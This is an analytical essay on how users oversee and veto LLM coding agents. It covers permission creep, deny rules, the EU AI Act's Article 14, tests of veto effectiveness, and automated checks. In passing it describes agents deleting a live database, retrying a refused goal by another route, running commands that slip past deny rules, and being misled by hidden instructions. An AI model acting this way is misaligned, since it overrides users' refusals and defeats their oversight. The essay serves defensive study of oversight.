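In practice, permissions tend to broaden. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026.

| What the system offers | Systems, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Limits on which files, services or networks the agent can reach | 16 |
| Requests for the user's approval while the agent works | 15 |
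| Rules that the user writes in advance | 14 |

These figures show only that the features exist. Wang and colleagues found that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, while nothing in these products systematically narrows it again. A user in a hurry has a reason to click to get past the prompt, but less reason to go back and remove a permission that isn't causing trouble. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to limits that were too loose for the task.

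Developers could let permissions expire, for instance when the task ends or after a month without use. Programs can also help users write rules, but not yet reliably. In one system that Wang and colleagues cite, a language model generated only about 71 percent of the necessary rules for an agent.

A written rule also needs something to enforce it. Several coding agents read their users' rules from a text file and rely on the model to follow them. Wang and colleagues compare this with "asking the agent to promise to behave". The alternative is a hard denial, a rule that the software checks before it runs anything, regardless of the model's output.

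Claude Code has both kinds. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, an automated check blocks the agent from uploading its changes. But the check rereads the conversation each time, so Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the software summarises a long session, as Summer Yue believes happened to hers. Anthropic tells users who want a guarantee to add a deny rule, which applies in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. However, deny rules match commands as written, and Anthropic notes that in one configuration the agent can run commands in forms that the rules don't recognise.

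The same product accepts broad refusals more readily than broad permissions. When a user switches to auto mode, the software suspends rules that would let the agent run any Python script or any command, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. Telling the agent "you can force-push", which means overwriting the shared history of a project, isn't enough. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers only that action. The agent also can't lift a restriction by deciding for itself that the user's condition for lifting it has been met.

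### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so the article would cover an agent that screens applicants but not one that books restaurants. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it safely with a stop button or similar control.

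These abilities correspond to understanding a notice and having the agent obey. Article 14 covers much less about whether the overseer sees each action in time or can realistically refuse it. It requires approval before an action only for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match. The overseer also usually works for the organisation that uses the system, so Article 14 gives a rejected applicant no veto.

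The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it under new deadlines that have been in force since July (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). It now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

How the article applies to agents is still debated. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that companies will have to show oversight of each consequential action, not just of the model. It points out that an agent's requests to read, export and delete data can each look harmless but together amount to theft. One commenter asks why the agent had all three permissions. The poster has a monitoring tool to promote, but the two positions are compatible, and the question of permissions comes first. The first of ten principles for managing the risks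 of agents in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

### Six tests

A stop button can satisfy an inspector without ever stopping anything. To find out whether a veto works, a developer has to try it.

| Test | How to run it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Occasionally show users an unwanted action that the software will never carry out | Share of these actions that users refuse, and share of the possible harm |
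| False vetoes | Later show users the full facts about actions they or their rules refused | Share of wanted actions that the veto blocked |
| Seen in time | Compare when users open each notice with the last moment at which a refusal works | Share opened early enough to decide |
| Stopping time | Press stop at random moments during tasks on dummy accounts | Time until the last unwanted effect, including the slowest case |
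| Loss after refusal | Run the same task twice, once with a yes and once with a no | Everything the user loses apart from the refused step |
| Repeat attempts | Refuse an action, then let the agent keep working until the next day | Attempts to reach the same result by any route |

The planted actions should be varied, and rarer than in the test of the consent ledger, so that people don't look harder than usual. Some should break an explicit instruction, some should have an unwelcome side effect, and some should be actions that only this particular user would mind. The last kind is hard to invent, but users can supply examples from their own past refusals.

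Airport security software inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screeners afterwards. This measures their attention and helps to maintain it, because screeners who almost never saw a weapon would stop expecting one. A developer who tests users this way should tell them that tests will happen and reveal each one straight afterwards. The measured catch rate may fall once the tests stop.

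Small tests can mislead. If users catch 36 of 200 planted actions, the catch rate is 18 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 5 points either way. With only 20 planted actions, the margin would be about 17 points, too wide to reliably tell a useless veto from a mediocre one. Even a perfect score can mislead, because an agent that fails to stop in one case out of 20 would still pass 60 stop tests in a row about 5 percent of the time.

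The test for repeat attempts should run past the point where the software summarises the conversation, because a refusal is most likely to disappear there. It should also count attempts made by a different method, such as the agent writing to the guests to suggest another week after the user has chosen to keep the dinner.

### Which step to repair

Suppose a developer tests an assistant that announces actions with a 30-minute window. The developer plants 200 unwanted actions and follows each one through the steps of the catch-rate formula. Users see 100 of the notices before the test ends. They understand 80 of those, and in 72 cases they are willing to accept the consequences of refusing. They refuse 45 in time, and the agent stops 36. The overall catch rate is

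0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.18.

The next table shows what one realistic repair to each step would achieve, with the other steps unchanged.

| Step | Now | After the repair | Repair | New catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the notice | 50% | 60% | Send fewer routine notices | 21.6% |
| Understands it | 80% | 90% | State the effects and assumptions | 20.3% |
| Can afford to refuse | 90% | 95% | Keep the rest of the plan after a refusal | 19.0% |
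| Answers in time | 62.5% | 90% | Lengthen the window | 25.9% |
| Agent obeys | 80% | 100% | Stop the agent from outside the model | 22.5% |

Repairing a step multiplies the overall catch rate by that step's new rate divided by its old one. Seeing the notice is the weakest step, but lengthening the window raises the catch rate most, because the step it repairs can be improved further without unacceptable drawbacks. Repairing the weakest step would produce less than half that gain. All five repairs together raise the catch rate to 46 percent, below the 55 percent required in the dinner example.

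Changing the silence rule does far more. If the agent asked and waited, only 28 of the 200 unwanted actions would go ahead, 20 because users misunderstood the notice and 8 because refusing would have hurt too much. The software would hold back the other 172, or 86 percent. It would also hold back some wanted actions, since users would miss half the requests. But even if the user lost every wanted action in that half, the arrangement would be worth 9 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.14, or +1.7 per action, compared with −7.4 for the original announcement.

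For an action that is nearly always welcome, the longer window would be the better repair.

### Whether automated checks should replace the user

Anthropic's automated check stopped most of the planted commands that its human testers approved, and fatigue doesn't affect it, so a developer might reasonably ask why the user should be involved at all.

Wang and colleagues argue that people are still essential. Their weakest argument is that in April 2026 none of the 21 systems they surveyed relied on a model to compare actions with the user's intent. That evidence is already out of date, because Anthropic now describes a check that blocks actions going beyond what the user asked for, and makes it the default.

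Their argument about missing information is much better. A check has to infer what users want from what they have said, and people leave things out. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may change the database, and a better model can't recover a preference nobody has expressed. In research that Wang and colleagues cite, letting agents ask clarifying questions improved their success on underspecified tasks by up to 74 percent. A check could perhaps find out about the guest leaving on Friday by reading the user's messages to friends, but many people would rather answer a question.

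Wang and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can mislead an agent with hidden instructions may be able to mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the contents of files and web pages from Claude Code's check, which uses mainly the user's messages and the agent's actions. However, the check may then miss evidence in those files that an action is a mistake. People can be deceived too, as were the volunteers who approved sending the raw invoice data.

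The two kinds of veto fail on different actions, so each action should go to the veto more likely to stop it if it is unwanted. Suppose an assistant proposes ten unwanted actions in a month. Six are plainly dangerous, and four look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the user's plans. A check that stops 89 percent of the dangerous actions and none of the harmless-looking ones stops 5.3 of the ten on average. If the assistant also asks the user about the harmless-looking actions, and the user refuses half of them, the total rises to 7.3. Asking about the dangerous actions too would add very little and would use up attention the user needs for the other four.

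Someone also needs to correct the check when it is wrong. In Claude Code, users can review recently blocked actions and approve one for another try. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Repeated blocks usually mean that the check lacks some fact about the user's setup. If the check allows something the user would have refused, that doesn't trigger a return to asking, and the user finds out only from a report or from the action's consequences.
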